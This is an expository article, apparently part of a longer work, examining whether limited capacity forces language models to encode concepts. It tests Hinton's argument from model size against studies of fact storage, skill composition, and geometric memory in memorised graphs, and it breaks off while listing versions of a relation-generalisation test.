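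Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total number of parameters is a better guide to their storage capacity than the number used per token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, such models used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much.

### What the figures leave out

A language model trained on ordinary text cannot devote all its capacity to facts. Its parameters must also handle grammar, vocabulary, reasoning and instruction following, and nobody has measured how capacity is divided among these uses. Much of the training text also contains little worth remembering. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text in a ratio of one to seven. Capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures per biography, but by a factor of only 1.3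 with 1,000 exposures. Putting a special token at the start of each biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to 2, which suggests that the shortfall came largely from how the model learned rather than from a lack of capacity.

The figures are also for independent facts, whereas most real facts are related. When Houliston and colleagues made the facts in their data more strongly correlated, smaller models could recall them. Converting a capacity in bits into a number of facts therefore requires knowing how strongly the facts depend on each other.

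Each fictional biography, for example, also states the city where the person works, which is always the city of the employer's headquarters. There are 263 employers, so storing the city separately for 10 million people could take up to 80 million bits. A model that has already stored each person's employer only needs to store one city per employer, which takes at most about 2,100 bits.

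## The argument from model size, premise by premise

A language model has limited capacity but can answer questions about an enormous number of relationships. According to the argument from model size, it must therefore encode concepts and work the relationships out. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has briefly made similar arguments in several interviews.

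### Hinton's statements

In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Hinton said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections (parameters), while the human brain has about 100 trillion. He argued that a chatbot nevertheless has far more knowledge than any person, and inferred that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". He didn't say what form the knowledge takes.

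He went further in June 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcribed by The Singju Post). Hinton had asked GPT-4, before it could search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It replied that the two work on very different scales of time and energy, but a compost heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb generates neutrons faster as it produces more of them. Both are chain reactions. Hinton believes that GPT-4 understood this analogy during training, because it had to fit thousands of times more knowledge than a person has into a hundredth as many connections. To compress information, he said, "you need to see analogies between different things". A model can encode the idea of a chain reaction once and then encode how particular chain reactions differ, which he called "a more efficient way of coding things than coding each of them separately".

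He used the same example in Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, and said that large models look for "common structure" because using it to encode things takes less space. He described the task to Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, as squeezing "trillions of bits of knowledge into only a trillion connections".

Those last figures do not show a shortage of space. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion connections could hold two trillion bits. The argument needs a count of relationships, which Hinton does not give in these interviews, and it needs several steps that he leaves implicit. Spelled out, it has four premises:

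1. The possible relationships between the things a model can discuss exceed its capacity to store them one by one.
2. The model answers correctly across all these relationships, not only the common ones.
3. If a model answers correctly about a relationship that it has not stored, it must compute the answer.
4. Computing the answer requires concept-level encoding.

### Premise 1: too many relationships to store

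Suppose a model can discuss 100,000 things. The table shows how many parameters it would need to store various facts about them at 2 bits per parameter.

| What the model stores about 100,000 things | Bits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Which of any two is larger, one bit per pair | 5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Their order from smallest to largest | 1.5 million | 760,000 |
| A relation that holds for 1 in 10,000 ordered pairs | 15 million | 7.4 million |
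| One bit for every ordered triple of things | 1 quadrillion | 500 trillion |

The table of size comparisons in the first row is large, but a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all of it and have nearly two thirds of its capacity left. In general, *n* things form about *n*²/2 pairs, so a model with P parameters can hold a table with one bit per pair for up to 2√P things. With a trillion parameters, the limit is 2 million things.

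A defender of the argument can reply that things differ in weight, price, age and much else besides size, and that each kind of comparison needs its own table. The 7-billion-parameter model would have room for only two such tables, and a trillion-parameter model would have room for 400. This makes a complete set of tables implausible for a small model, though the number of tables needed depends on how many kinds of comparison the model can make.

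The counting argument is much weaker for relations that hold between few pairs. "Capital of" holds for only about 200 of the 10 billion ordered pairs that 100,000 things can form, and a list of capitals can leave out the rest. Even a relation that holds for a million pairs, as in the third row, takes only 15 million bits, and a thousand such relations would fit in about 7.4 billion parameters. Most facts in an encyclopedia involve sparse relations like these, so limited size doesn't stop a model from storing them one by one.

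A table of answers about combinations of three things, however, would be too large. In the question "Would A protect B from C?", A might be an umbrella, B a book and C rain. There are a quadrillion ways to fill in the three blanks from 100,000 things. At two bits per parameter, storing one bit for each would take 500 trillion parameters, or 500 times Hinton's figure for the biggest chatbots. Even if every 16-bit parameter held a full 16 bits, the table would still take 62.5 trillion parameters.

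The number of parameters needed depends on how often the answer is yes. If A would protect B from C in one case out of a thousand, a list of those cases would need about 5.7 trillion parameters. If the relation held for only one triple in a billion, the list would need only 16 million. Premise 1 is therefore true of relations that hold for a substantial share of all combinations, and it becomes much stronger as the combinations include more items.

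### Premise 2: correct answers across the whole range

No current model can store a complete table of a quadrillion answers, but this is evidence about how a model answers only if it gets most of those questions right. A model that could answer questions about only the million triples people write about might still be looking the answers up in a list.

A random sample is enough to estimate a model's accuracy over a quadrillion questions. If the model answers 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen triples correctly, its accuracy over the full set is very probably within two percentage points of 90%. The sample must be random because people tend to ask about things that other people have written about.

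Hinton's question about how a compost heap is like an atom bomb is a single, hand-picked example. He points out that most people cannot answer it, but people outside OpenAI cannot check whether GPT-4's training data contained the comparison. Even if it did not, GPT-4 may have derived the analogy only when Hinton asked. Separate descriptions of compost heaps and atom bombs would be enough for that, without any shared encoding of chain reactions.

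The level of accuracy matters too, because an unreliable table is cheaper to store. If yes and no are equally likely and the answers are unrelated to one another, a table that is right with probability *a* needs at least this many bits per entry:

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

At 90% accuracy this is 0.53 bits, so the table of triples still needs about 265 trillion parameters. At 60% accuracy it is 0.03 bits, and the table needs about 15 trillion. A model that does only slightly better than chance therefore gives the argument much less support. Lehmann and colleagues' models contradicted their own figures when comparing rivers, so researchers have to measure accuracy on unusual pairs rather than assume it.

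### Counting against the training text

Another version of the argument does not need a figure for bits per parameter, because it compares the number of combinations with the amount of training text rather than with the number of parameters. If the text is too short to contain most combinations, a model that handles most of them must have learned something more general than a list of the ones it read.

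In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) develop the argument from model size for skills, which they define broadly as whatever a reader needs to understand a passage. One of their examples is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader must know how pronouns work, what "because" implies and that demonstrations sometimes turn violent.

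In Arora and Goyal's theory, each passage requires *k* skills drawn at random from a long list. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood a passage, and its competence at a skill is its success rate on passages that require that skill. Arora and Goyal assume that errors on these questions closely track the model's excess loss, the part of its prediction error not due to the inherent unpredictability of text. They also rely on scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls as model size and training data increase. Under the law they use, increasing both tenfold roughly halves the excess loss.

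The main result comes from joining test passages at random into pairs. A pair counts as wrong if either passage in it is wrong, so after a tenfold increase in scale halves a model's excess loss, the model gets pairs wrong about as often as it got single passages wrong before. Each pair requires 2*k* random skills, or equivalently *k* random pairs of skills. Any guarantee the theory gave for single skills before the increase therefore holds for pairs of skills afterwards. A second tenfold increase extends the guarantee to combinations of four skills, and a third to eight.

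Arora and Goyal illustrate this with a list of 10,000 skills and a model that is good at individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens. Three tenfold increases bring the training text to 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens, and the model should now be proficient in most combinations of eight skills. There are (10⁴)⁸, or 10³², such combinations. Ignoring the order of the skills reduces the number to about 2.5 × 10²⁷, still far more than the text could have contained.

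The theory's weak point is that it assumes generalisation from the start. Scaling laws describe a model's error on text it has not trained on, and by this count most of that text requires new combinations of skills. If error on it keeps falling, the model must already be handling new combinations. The theory calculates how much the model must combine skills to fit the scaling laws, but does not explain how it does so. It also assumes that skills mix at random in ordinary text, covers only text like the training data, and allows for some combinations that the model never learns.

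#### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested the idea on real models. Their program picks *k* skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor or self-serving bias, and one of 100 topics, such as sewing. The model must write at most *k* − 1 sentences on the topic that illustrate all the skills. On the topic of duelling, for example, GPT-4 had to combine self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. Its duellist compared his certain victory to an object falling to the ground, and said he could lose only because of "an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy". (The answer was a sentence too long, which GPT-4 corrected when asked to check it.)

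GPT-4 graded the texts and gave full marks to those that illustrated every skill, kept to the topic and the length limit, and made sense. Each model had three attempts at each of 100 combinations, and the best attempt counted. The table shows the percentage of combinations that earned full marks.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
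| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

To find out whether GPT-4's successes were new, Yu and colleagues estimated how many combinations its training text could have contained. They used a stricter version of the test, which left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4's success rate in this version was 12% for five skills and 8% for six. On average, each remaining skill occurred at a rate of at most 1.44%, and each topic at a rate of at most 0.22%, in a corpus of at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of examples of a given combination of five skills and a topic is at most

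0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

At most 7% of the five-skill combinations can therefore have appeared in the corpus. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so more than a third of its successes must have been on new combinations. For six skills, the expected number is at most 0.001, and by the same reasoning nearly all the successes were on new combinations.

The result for six skills is more robust than the one for five. Yu and colleagues took their frequencies from RedPajama, a public collection of text, because OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training data secret. If GPT-4 trained on ten times as much text, the bound for five skills rises to 0.7 and the conclusion fails, but the bound for six rises only to 0.01. Yu and colleagues checked the independence assumption for pairs of skills but not for larger groups. The rates of 12% and 8% also probably represent only about five and three successes, because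 leaving out 17 of the 101 skills would remove most of the 100 combinations.

Having GPT-4 grade its own work is less of a problem than it may seem. Five researchers who tried the grading disagreed with each other more than GPT-4 disagreed with their average. When LLaMA-2-70B was the grader, GPT-4 still earned full marks on 63% of five-skill combinations and 27% of six-skill ones, though this was on the easier version of the test.

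A more important limitation for the argument from model size is that the prompt defined every skill and gave an example of each. Skill-Mix shows that GPT-4 could combine skills in ways it had probably never read, but it reveals little about how the parameters store relationships between things.

#### Training and the ability to combine

The ability to combine skills may depend less on size than the Skill-Mix scores suggest. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) improved the scores of two small models without making them larger, by fine-tuning them on 13,957 texts by GPT-4 that each illustrated one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills drew only on 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The main test used 48 other skills, in areas such as logic and theory of mind, which had appeared in the fine-tuning texts only one at a time.

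LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's success rate at combining three of these other skills rose from 4% to 37%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 8% to 49%. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 only on the texts with one skill, its success rate reached just 5%. So the improvement must have come from practice at combining skills, and not only from knowing each one better. But the fully fine-tuned LLaMA-2 succeeded only 9% of the time with four skills and 2% with five.

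A model may also fail to combine skills because it lacks one of them. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B has low accuracy on two Skill-Mix skills, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that when the prompt demonstrates the skills, success depends on whether the model recognises that it has to combine them and matches each one to the right step.

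Work on other tasks gives mixed results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes models trained on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, which the player combines by arithmetic to reach a target. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers when given 32 attempts at each. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) reports that models trained on single skills combined them better when the training examples were formatted for combination. The improvement averaged 8.8% in a test where the models had to choose two skills out of three.

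*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) is the clearest counterexample. In two Qwen models, skills trained alongside particular partner skills worked with those partners 98% and 95% of the time. With newly trained versions of the same partners, the rates fell to 13% and 0.5%, and the skills did not combine with partners absent from their training. The study is small and uses a single training method, but it shows that a model can learn specific combinations of skills without learning to combine skills in general. Researchers therefore need to test premise 2 for each kind of combination, because success with one does not establish it for the others.

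### Premise 3: what a model has not stored, it must compute

Sloan (2025), in *What's the smallest possible LLM?*, illustrates the choice between storing and computing with a program that squares whole numbers from 1 to 10. The program can multiply the number by itself or look up the answer in a list of ten squares. Using the list takes more memory but less computation.

Premise 3 is close to true by definition, but it has exceptions. The answer may come from the prompt or a web search, so it matters that GPT-4 could not search the web when Hinton questioned it. A model can also be right by luck or by following a surface cue, such as the order in which the question names two things. Testing on random pairs and asking each question in both orders deals with most of these cases.

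The premise is also weaker than it looks, because "compute" covers very simple operations. Reading two positions from a list to check which is higher and unpacking a compressed file are both computations. Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* applies the idea of compression to language models in general. The models are trained on tens of terabytes of text but take up only gigabytes. The article attributes both their recall of specific web pages and their answers to new questions to lossy compression, which discards some detail to save space. On this view, computing an answer does not make a model fundamentally different from a memory.

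Hinton draws a stronger conclusion from the same contrast. In the interview with Mounk, he says that a table of common phrases could predict "chips" after "fish and", but predicting the next word really well requires understanding what someone has said. The table's failure supports premise 3, while the claim about understanding is closer to premise 4.

### Premise 4: computing requires concept-level encoding

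Concept-level encoding is one way for a model to save space, but there are others. Suppose a model sorts 100,000 things into 1,000 categories, such as vehicles and kitchenware. It also stores a table with one bit for each pair of categories, showing which contains the larger things. The category labels take about 1 million bits and the table about 500,000, for a total of 1.5 million, the same as for the complete order from smallest to largest. This scheme contains no sizes and cannot compare two vehicles. Yet it would get most random comparisons right if things in different categories differed clearly in size, because two things chosen at random seldom belong to the same category.

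Categories also make the triples few enough to store. A table of which categories protect which others from what would have a billion entries, one for each ordered triple of categories. At one bit per entry, it would take 500 million parameters and fit in a very small model. The same table for individual things would be 500 times too big for a trillion-parameter model.

A defender of premise 4 could answer that a category label is a description of a thing, from which new relationships follow. That is fair, since such labels are property-level encoding. But if labels count as concepts, the argument's conclusion becomes modest. With one bit per thing, recording whether it belongs to the larger half, a model could get 75% of random comparisons right. It would always be right when the two things came from different halves, which is about half the time, and guessing would get half of the rest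 right. A one-bit label is far less than Hinton has in mind when he says that GPT-4 has the idea of a chain reaction.

Combinations can also come from chaining. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as points in a network and links two skills when a model has learned to combine them. The model can perform a complex task if a path of links connects all the skills the task needs. When there are enough links, most skills become connected quite suddenly, and many new combinations become possible at once. The stored links can still be far fewer than the combinations they allow. This is a theory of skills, but the same reasoning applies to facts if a model can follow one stored fact to the next.

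General compression methods can work without concepts. A ZIP program shortens text by replacing a repeated string of characters with a pointer to an earlier copy. In an article about compost heaps and atom bombs, it would save space wherever the words "chain reaction" occurred again, but it would not connect the heaps with the bombs if the article described them in different words.

Hinton also has a reason besides their size for expecting more than this from language models. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he says that analogical reasoning becomes particularly easy once a network has learned large vectors. This is a plausible reason to think that language models compress information by finding analogies, but it is a claim about how networks learn, which counting relationships cannot support.

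The count establishes that no model contains a complete table of combinations such as the quadrillion triples. If a model also answers a random sample of them accurately, it must use some of its stored information for many different combinations. This information could be a rich description of each thing, a category label, or links that the model chains together, all of which are small enough to fit. The count does not establish that a lack of space made the model share information in this way. In an interview published by AIhub, Hinton himself discussed networks that have far more parameters than they need and could fit random outputs, but that still find the structure in real data.

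## Limited capacity as a cause of concept-level encoding

A language model may be too small to store a table of relationships and yet encode concepts for some other reason. If limited capacity is the cause, models large enough to store a table should tend to do so, and smaller models should be more likely to learn a compact encoding. If it is not, concept-level encoding should also appear in models that could easily store a table. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with small networks and artificial data.

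### Rules and lists in small networks

Suppose two networks need a shared binary code for five shapes in five colours. They could give each of the 25 combinations its own code word. A message would then take 5 bits, but each network would have to store 25 entries. Using separate codes for shape and colour would lengthen the message to 6 bits but reduce the number of entries to 10.

Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, used this trade-off to predict when a network would learn a structured code. They expected it when the number of parameters lay between

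*k*(|P| + |N| + |Σ|) and *k* × *l* × |D|

The lower limit is the space needed for the rules of the language. In the main experiment, each description gave six properties with ten possible values each, so there were a million possible descriptions. The language that generates them has 61 rules (|P|), six properties (|N|) and 60 values (|Σ|), so the lower limit is 127*k*. The upper limit is the space needed for a plain list of the training examples, where |D| is the number of examples and *l* is the length of a message in bits. With 24-bit messages and, say, 10,000 examples, it would be 240,000*k*. Since *k* can be any positive whole number, the prediction is loose.

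One network turned each description into a binary message, and another had to reconstruct the description from it. Each pair of networks had between 72,000 and 1.5 million parameters. Distinguishing a million descriptions takes at least 20 bits, while a structured code, which has a separate part for each property, takes 24. The smallest networks succeeded only when messages were long enough for the structured code. Larger networks also succeeded with slightly shorter messages, which is possible only if the code does not fully separate the properties. This supports the idea that a structured code needs fewer parameters.

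The experiments did not find the predicted upper limit on network size. Above about 366,000 parameters, the networks almost always handled combinations of values they had not seen in training. One of the rare exceptions, a run with 971,400 parameters, memorised its training examples and got every validation example wrong. Resnick and colleagues suggested that even their largest networks might have been too small to memorise the examples, or that training might favour structure anyway. Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation in a smaller version of the task, with four properties and 10,000 descriptions. A table listing a message for every description would take about 160,000 bits at 16 bits per message. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest network could have stored about 20 times that much, yet it did not overfit.

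### Arithmetic and capital cities

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) found a much sharper effect of size. They trained four transformers on single-digit additions and subtractions, leaving out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. They also trained models of the same four designs on 50 statements of the form "Capital of X is Y", and then on both tasks together. They tested each model ten times on each of the four omitted problems.

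| Parameters (arithmetic version) | Missing sums, arithmetic only | Capitals, capitals only | Missing sums, both tasks | Capitals, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8% | 0 of 40 | 2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 88% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The results for separate training match the causal claim's prediction. Only the model that could not memorise the capitals worked out the missing sums. The pattern persisted when Barron and White gave all the models the same regularisation (settings that discourage overfitting). Training the largest model for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000 did not help it work out the missing sums.

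The joint training results are harder to reconcile with the claim. The model with 5,260 parameters now clearly lacked capacity, since it failed to recall some of the capitals and even some sums from its training data. Barron and White point out that this should have made it more likely to learn the rule for arithmetic, but it still failed on every sum left out of training. The smallest model did not learn the rule either, and got only 31% of additions and 39% of subtractions right.

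The smallest model's success was also narrow. It had answered four missing single-digit sums without learning a general procedure for adding. On sums with numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and fewer than 5% of the new subtractions. It may also have been large enough to store the training answers as a table. The 196 training sums have 19 possible answers for each operation, so a list of their answers takes about 830 bits. At 0.78 bits per parameter, the lowest of the measured rates, the model's 1,460 parameters would hold about 1,140 bits. However, that rate comes from larger models, and a model this small also has to learn the format of the sums.

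Studies of other tasks disagree about the effect of model size. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) is especially relevant to Hinton's view that a shortage of connections drives models to find analogies. Models whose vectors had 64 coordinates almost never learned to reason by analogy. Those with 128 or 256 learned it more often, but those with 512 had more difficulty again. The ability to chain relations together, by contrast, improved steadily with size. In *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, enlarging models from 1 million to 25 million parameters made no noticeable difference to how well they handled new combinations of operations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mention work by Xinyi Wang and others in which larger models could be worse at reasoning over facts stored in their parameters, possibly because they memorised too much. A shortage of space may help with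 some of these tasks, but clearly not with all of them.

### Finding routes in a memorised graph

The strongest evidence against the claim that limited capacity causes concept-level encoding comes from models that had room for a lookup table but learned something else. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a layout called a path-star graph to defeat models trained on next-token prediction. It resembles a map with thousands of roads leading out of a central town. Each road passes through the same number of villages, and the villages' names give no clue to which road they are on. When a prompt lists the links and asks for the route to a village at the end of a road, such models fail on even tiny maps.

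Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead trained the model to store the map in its parameters. Some training examples named a place and one of its neighbours, together covering every link in both directions. Others gave the last village on a road, followed by the full route to it from the centre. The route examples covered 75% of the roads, and they tested the model on routes along the remaining 25%.

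Only the first step of a route is difficult, because each later village is the only way forward from the one before. To choose the first village by lookup, the model would have to start from the last one and trace the road back link by link before producing a word. In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers trained the model only on this first step, so it got no help from the rest of the route.

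It still reached 100% accuracy on the unseen roads in the best cases, on maps of up to 50,000 places. Guessing would be right about once in several thousand attempts. Mamba, a different type of sequence model, also succeeded. When the researchers froze the vectors for the places at random values, which prevents them from encoding the map, a transformer failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data.

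The trained vectors suggest how the model did it. The first and last villages on a road had more similar vectors than villages on different roads, even when the road's route was not in the training data. The model can therefore pick the village next to the centre whose vector is most similar to the destination's, without tracing the road. This is geometric memory, in which the vectors relate places that never appeared together in training.

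### Explanations that fail

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a similar arrangement of vectors in models trained only on links between neighbours, which suggests that practice at finding routes is not needed to organise them. When they fine-tuned such a model on first steps, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen roads before its performance collapsed. They take the brief success as a sign that the geometry existed before fine-tuning.

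Lack of space does not explain the geometry either. The main transformer used vectors with 384 coordinates. Nichani and colleagues' result implies that a single matrix of that width can store roughly 384², or 147,000, associations, which is more than the 100,000 or so links, counted in both directions, in a map of 50,000 places. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this directly on tiny maps. They froze the vectors of a simple network and left one trainable matrix between them, which forces the network to use lookup storage. It memorised every link. When the vectors were free to change, the same network developed a geometry, even with 512 coordinates per vector for a map of about 15 places, and without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorisation.

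In these experiments, training found a lookup table sooner than a geometry. In wide networks on tiny maps, lookup storage took about two training steps and a geometry about 100. A table only has to copy the links in the data, whereas a geometry has to combine them. The exact ratio is only a rough guide, because the two-step result used a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step) than the one that produced geometries. In narrower networks, lookup storage took 500 steps or more. But a wide network can memorise the links almost at once and still go on to reorganise them, so ease of learning cannot explain why it forms a geometry.

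Finally, training might gradually compress what a model has stored, even when space is plentiful. That would explain a geometry only if the geometry took fewer bits than a lookup table. For a map with about as many links as places, Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that a lookup table takes at most about twice as many bits as a geometry, and often no more than the geometry. For 10,000 roads from a centre, with six places on each road including the centre, their formulas give about 16 bits per place for a table with each link in one direction, 31 bits for a table with both directions, and 34 bits for a geometry, leaving out constant factors. They reach a similar result when they measure complexity by the size of the parameter values. The factor of two comes partly from storing links in both directions, but on small maps a geometry appeared even when the model was trained on links in only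 one direction.

Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments with random facts support the same conclusion. With 512 coordinates, their models had enough room outside the subject vectors to store every fact, but they stored the facts in those vectors whenever training could change the vectors. Random facts cannot be compressed, so saving space was not the reason. However, the models could not infer anything new from these facts, as they could from the routes.

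### Slow and fast patterns

To find out where a geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a network made up only of trainable vectors, where the score for two items is the dot product of their vectors. One of their maps is a ring of 15 items. Each coordinate of the vectors assigns a number to every item, forming a pattern around the ring. A slow pattern rises and falls once around the ring, so neighbours have similar numbers. A fast pattern swings between positive and negative from one item to the next. Any set of vectors on the ring is a mixture of slow and fast patterns, called the eigenvectors of the graph.

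With the vectors in a table V, one row per item, each training step is

V ← V + η C V

Here η is the learning rate, and C is a matrix that compares the true links with the model's current predictions. At the start, the vectors are nearly at right angles, so each item mostly predicts itself. For a pattern that goes round the ring *j* times, multiplying by C then amounts to multiplying by about

2(cos(2π*j*/15) − 1)

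This is −0.17 for the slowest pattern (*j* = 1) and −3.96 for the fastest (*j* = 7). If C stayed the same, with a learning rate of 0.01, the slowest pattern would keep 84% of its strength after 100 steps and the fastest would keep 2%.

In fact, C changes as the vectors do. Its effect on the slow patterns fades to zero, so they stop shrinking while the fast ones continue to disappear. A few slow patterns remain, in which items a few steps apart have similar values and items on opposite sides have very different ones. The vectors now reflect distances across the whole ring, even though the training data covers only neighbours.

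Limited space plays no part in this process. The network ended up using two patterns even though it had 100 coordinates for each item, far more than it needed. Earlier theories explained the same preference for slow patterns by narrow vectors, explicit regularisation or training on longer paths.

The account is incomplete, though, because a network this simple has no separate matrix to store an ordinary lookup table. The account explains what a geometry looks like when one forms, but not why a deeper network would form a geometry instead of a table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave that question open. They also found that a transformer's geometry is less tidy than the simple network's, and suspect that transformers also tend to form a geometry but combine it with some lookup storage.

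The mixture depends on how training is set up. In one series of tests on the ring, all with 512 coordinates, networks formed a geometry when they started from small random vectors, but used pure lookup storage when they started from much larger ones with a low learning rate. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay brought the geometry back. Capacity cannot explain the difference, because the networks were all the same size. However, weight decay penalises large parameter values, so pressure towards simpler solutions can help a geometry to form, even if that pressure isn't required.

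### Memorising without a geometry

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found that near-perfect memorisation often leaves no detectable geometry. They trained eight-layer transformers to name the next item in maps of 60 items, and every model reached at least 99.9% accuracy. They then used a rank correlation to check whether items further apart on the map also had vectors further apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of distances were in the same order, and 0 that their orders were unrelated.

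| Map | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 |
| Ring | 0.04 |
| Random map with three links from each item | 0.33 |
| Small-world map (a ring-like map with some links moved at random) | 0.63 |

The results were similar when the models trained on walks of eight steps. Reddy and colleagues think the difference depends on how interchangeable the items are. Every item on a ring has the same role, so many arrangements of the vectors fit the task equally well. Items on an irregular map have different roles, so fewer arrangements fit. Moving links at random on a regular map removed its symmetries and raised the correlation, which supports this explanation.

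The figure for the ring is weak evidence on its own. Links on this ring run one way, so the item just behind any given item is 59 steps away, even though the two would be adjacent if the vectors formed a circle. Even a perfect circle would therefore score zero. The chain doesn't have this problem, and Reddy and colleagues report the same overall pattern with links in both directions.

This seems to conflict with the geometries that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found on rings and other regular maps, but the two groups trained and tested their models differently. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used much shallower networks for their small maps. They also count as geometric a zigzag arrangement in which neighbours have very different vectors and items two steps apart have similar ones. A test based on distance could miss this arrangement, and Reddy and colleagues accept that other kinds of test might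 find structure where theirs did not.

Neither set of results fits an explanation based on limited capacity. Any map of 60 items can be stored in 3,600 bits, one for each ordered pair, and the main models of Reddy and colleagues had at least 1.5 million parameters. These models could have stored the small-world map as a table many times over, yet their vectors partly reflected its distances. Making the models wider did not reliably produce such a geometry on the other maps. Among models of the same size, whether a geometry formed depended mostly on the shape of the data.

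### Time and variety

Capacity could still matter before it runs out, by changing how quickly a model memorises. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats memorising examples and learning a rule as a race. In its experiments, smaller models took longer to memorise the same data. Across models and datasets, this time depended roughly on the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill. A small model may therefore have longer to learn a rule before it has memorised all the examples.

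But according to *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), greater capacity speeds up both memorising and rule learning, so a smaller model is not necessarily better at learning the rule before it memorises the examples. More data has a clearer effect because it delays memorisation. With 1,024 or 2,048 examples, the models memorised the data before they could learn one difficult rule, but with about 4,000 they learned it.

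The idea of a race also assumes that a model stops learning structure once it has memorised the data. Barron and White's largest model behaved that way, since it was still failing on the missing sums after 1.5 million steps. But the tiny networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues developed their geometry long after a lookup table could have fitted the links.

The variety of the data may matter more than its quantity. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image models while varying the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of possible combinations covered in training. Success on new combinations depended on the diversity of the data, not just the amount. When training covered more combinations, the models formed vectors that were sums of separate parts, one for each concept. They prove that with vectors of this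 form, a few combinations are enough to work out all the rest.

This complicates a result that otherwise favours the causal claim. Morris and colleagues found that models began to do better on new text once the training data exceeded their capacity. Lack of space may have forced the models to generalise, but the greater variety of examples in a larger dataset could also explain the improvement.

### Where a table would be much longer

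The path-star experiments show that a model can develop a geometry without a shortage of space, but a shortage could still have an effect in large language models. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used purely symbolic tasks, in which each place was a single token, and small and medium-sized models trained from scratch. They describe the step to natural language as highly non-trivial, because names vary in form and texts express the same relationship in many ways. They also acknowledge that a subtler kind of pressure, which their complexity measures do not capture, may explain the geometry.

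Their argument about compression depends on the links being few and arbitrary, so that a table and a geometry take about the same space. Much of what a language model learns is far more redundant. For example, a list of things in order of size is far shorter than a table of all their size comparisons. If training tends to favour shorter descriptions, it could favour the list even in a model with room for the whole table. The model would then encode sizes because the facts are redundant, and this would apply equally to larger and smaller models. An experiment could distinguish this from the effect of limited capacity by training models of different sizes on the same redundant facts and testing them on relationships left out of training.

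## The relation-generalisation test and its controls

Since the 1980s, researchers have trained systems on some of the relationships between a set of things, withheld others, and checked whether the systems supply the missing ones. "Relation-generalisation test" is a descriptive label for all such experiments, not the name of a benchmark. It covers Barron and White's missing sums, the unseen roads of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, and tests on ordinary facts.

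### Six versions of the test

Suppose an island has 40 towns, divided into four provinces of ten towns each, stacked from north to south. An experimenter writes a training text that gives each town's province and says which of two towns is further north for 700 of the 780 possible pairs. The other 80 pairs are for testing. The towns are in different provinces in 60 of these pairs and in the same province in the other 20. The experimenter has chosen the test pairs so that the training facts imply every answer.

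The test has six main versions, in rough order of difficulty:

1. A new wording of a stored fact. The training text says that Arlen lies north of Brask, and the question is which of the two is further north.
2. A held-out pair. The question compares Arlen with Corvo, and the training text never does.
3. A reversed fact. The question is whether Brask lies south of Arlen.
4. A chain of two facts. The text says that Arlen's twin town is Dunmar and that Dunmar lies north of Corvo. The question is whether Arlen's twin town lies north of Corvo.
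5. A new concept introduced by a few facts. An extra text says only that a new town, Elsby, lies south of Arlen and north of Brask. The questions compare Elsby with the other towns.
6. A held-out relation. The question is which of two towns has longer midsummer days, and no training text mentions day length on the island.

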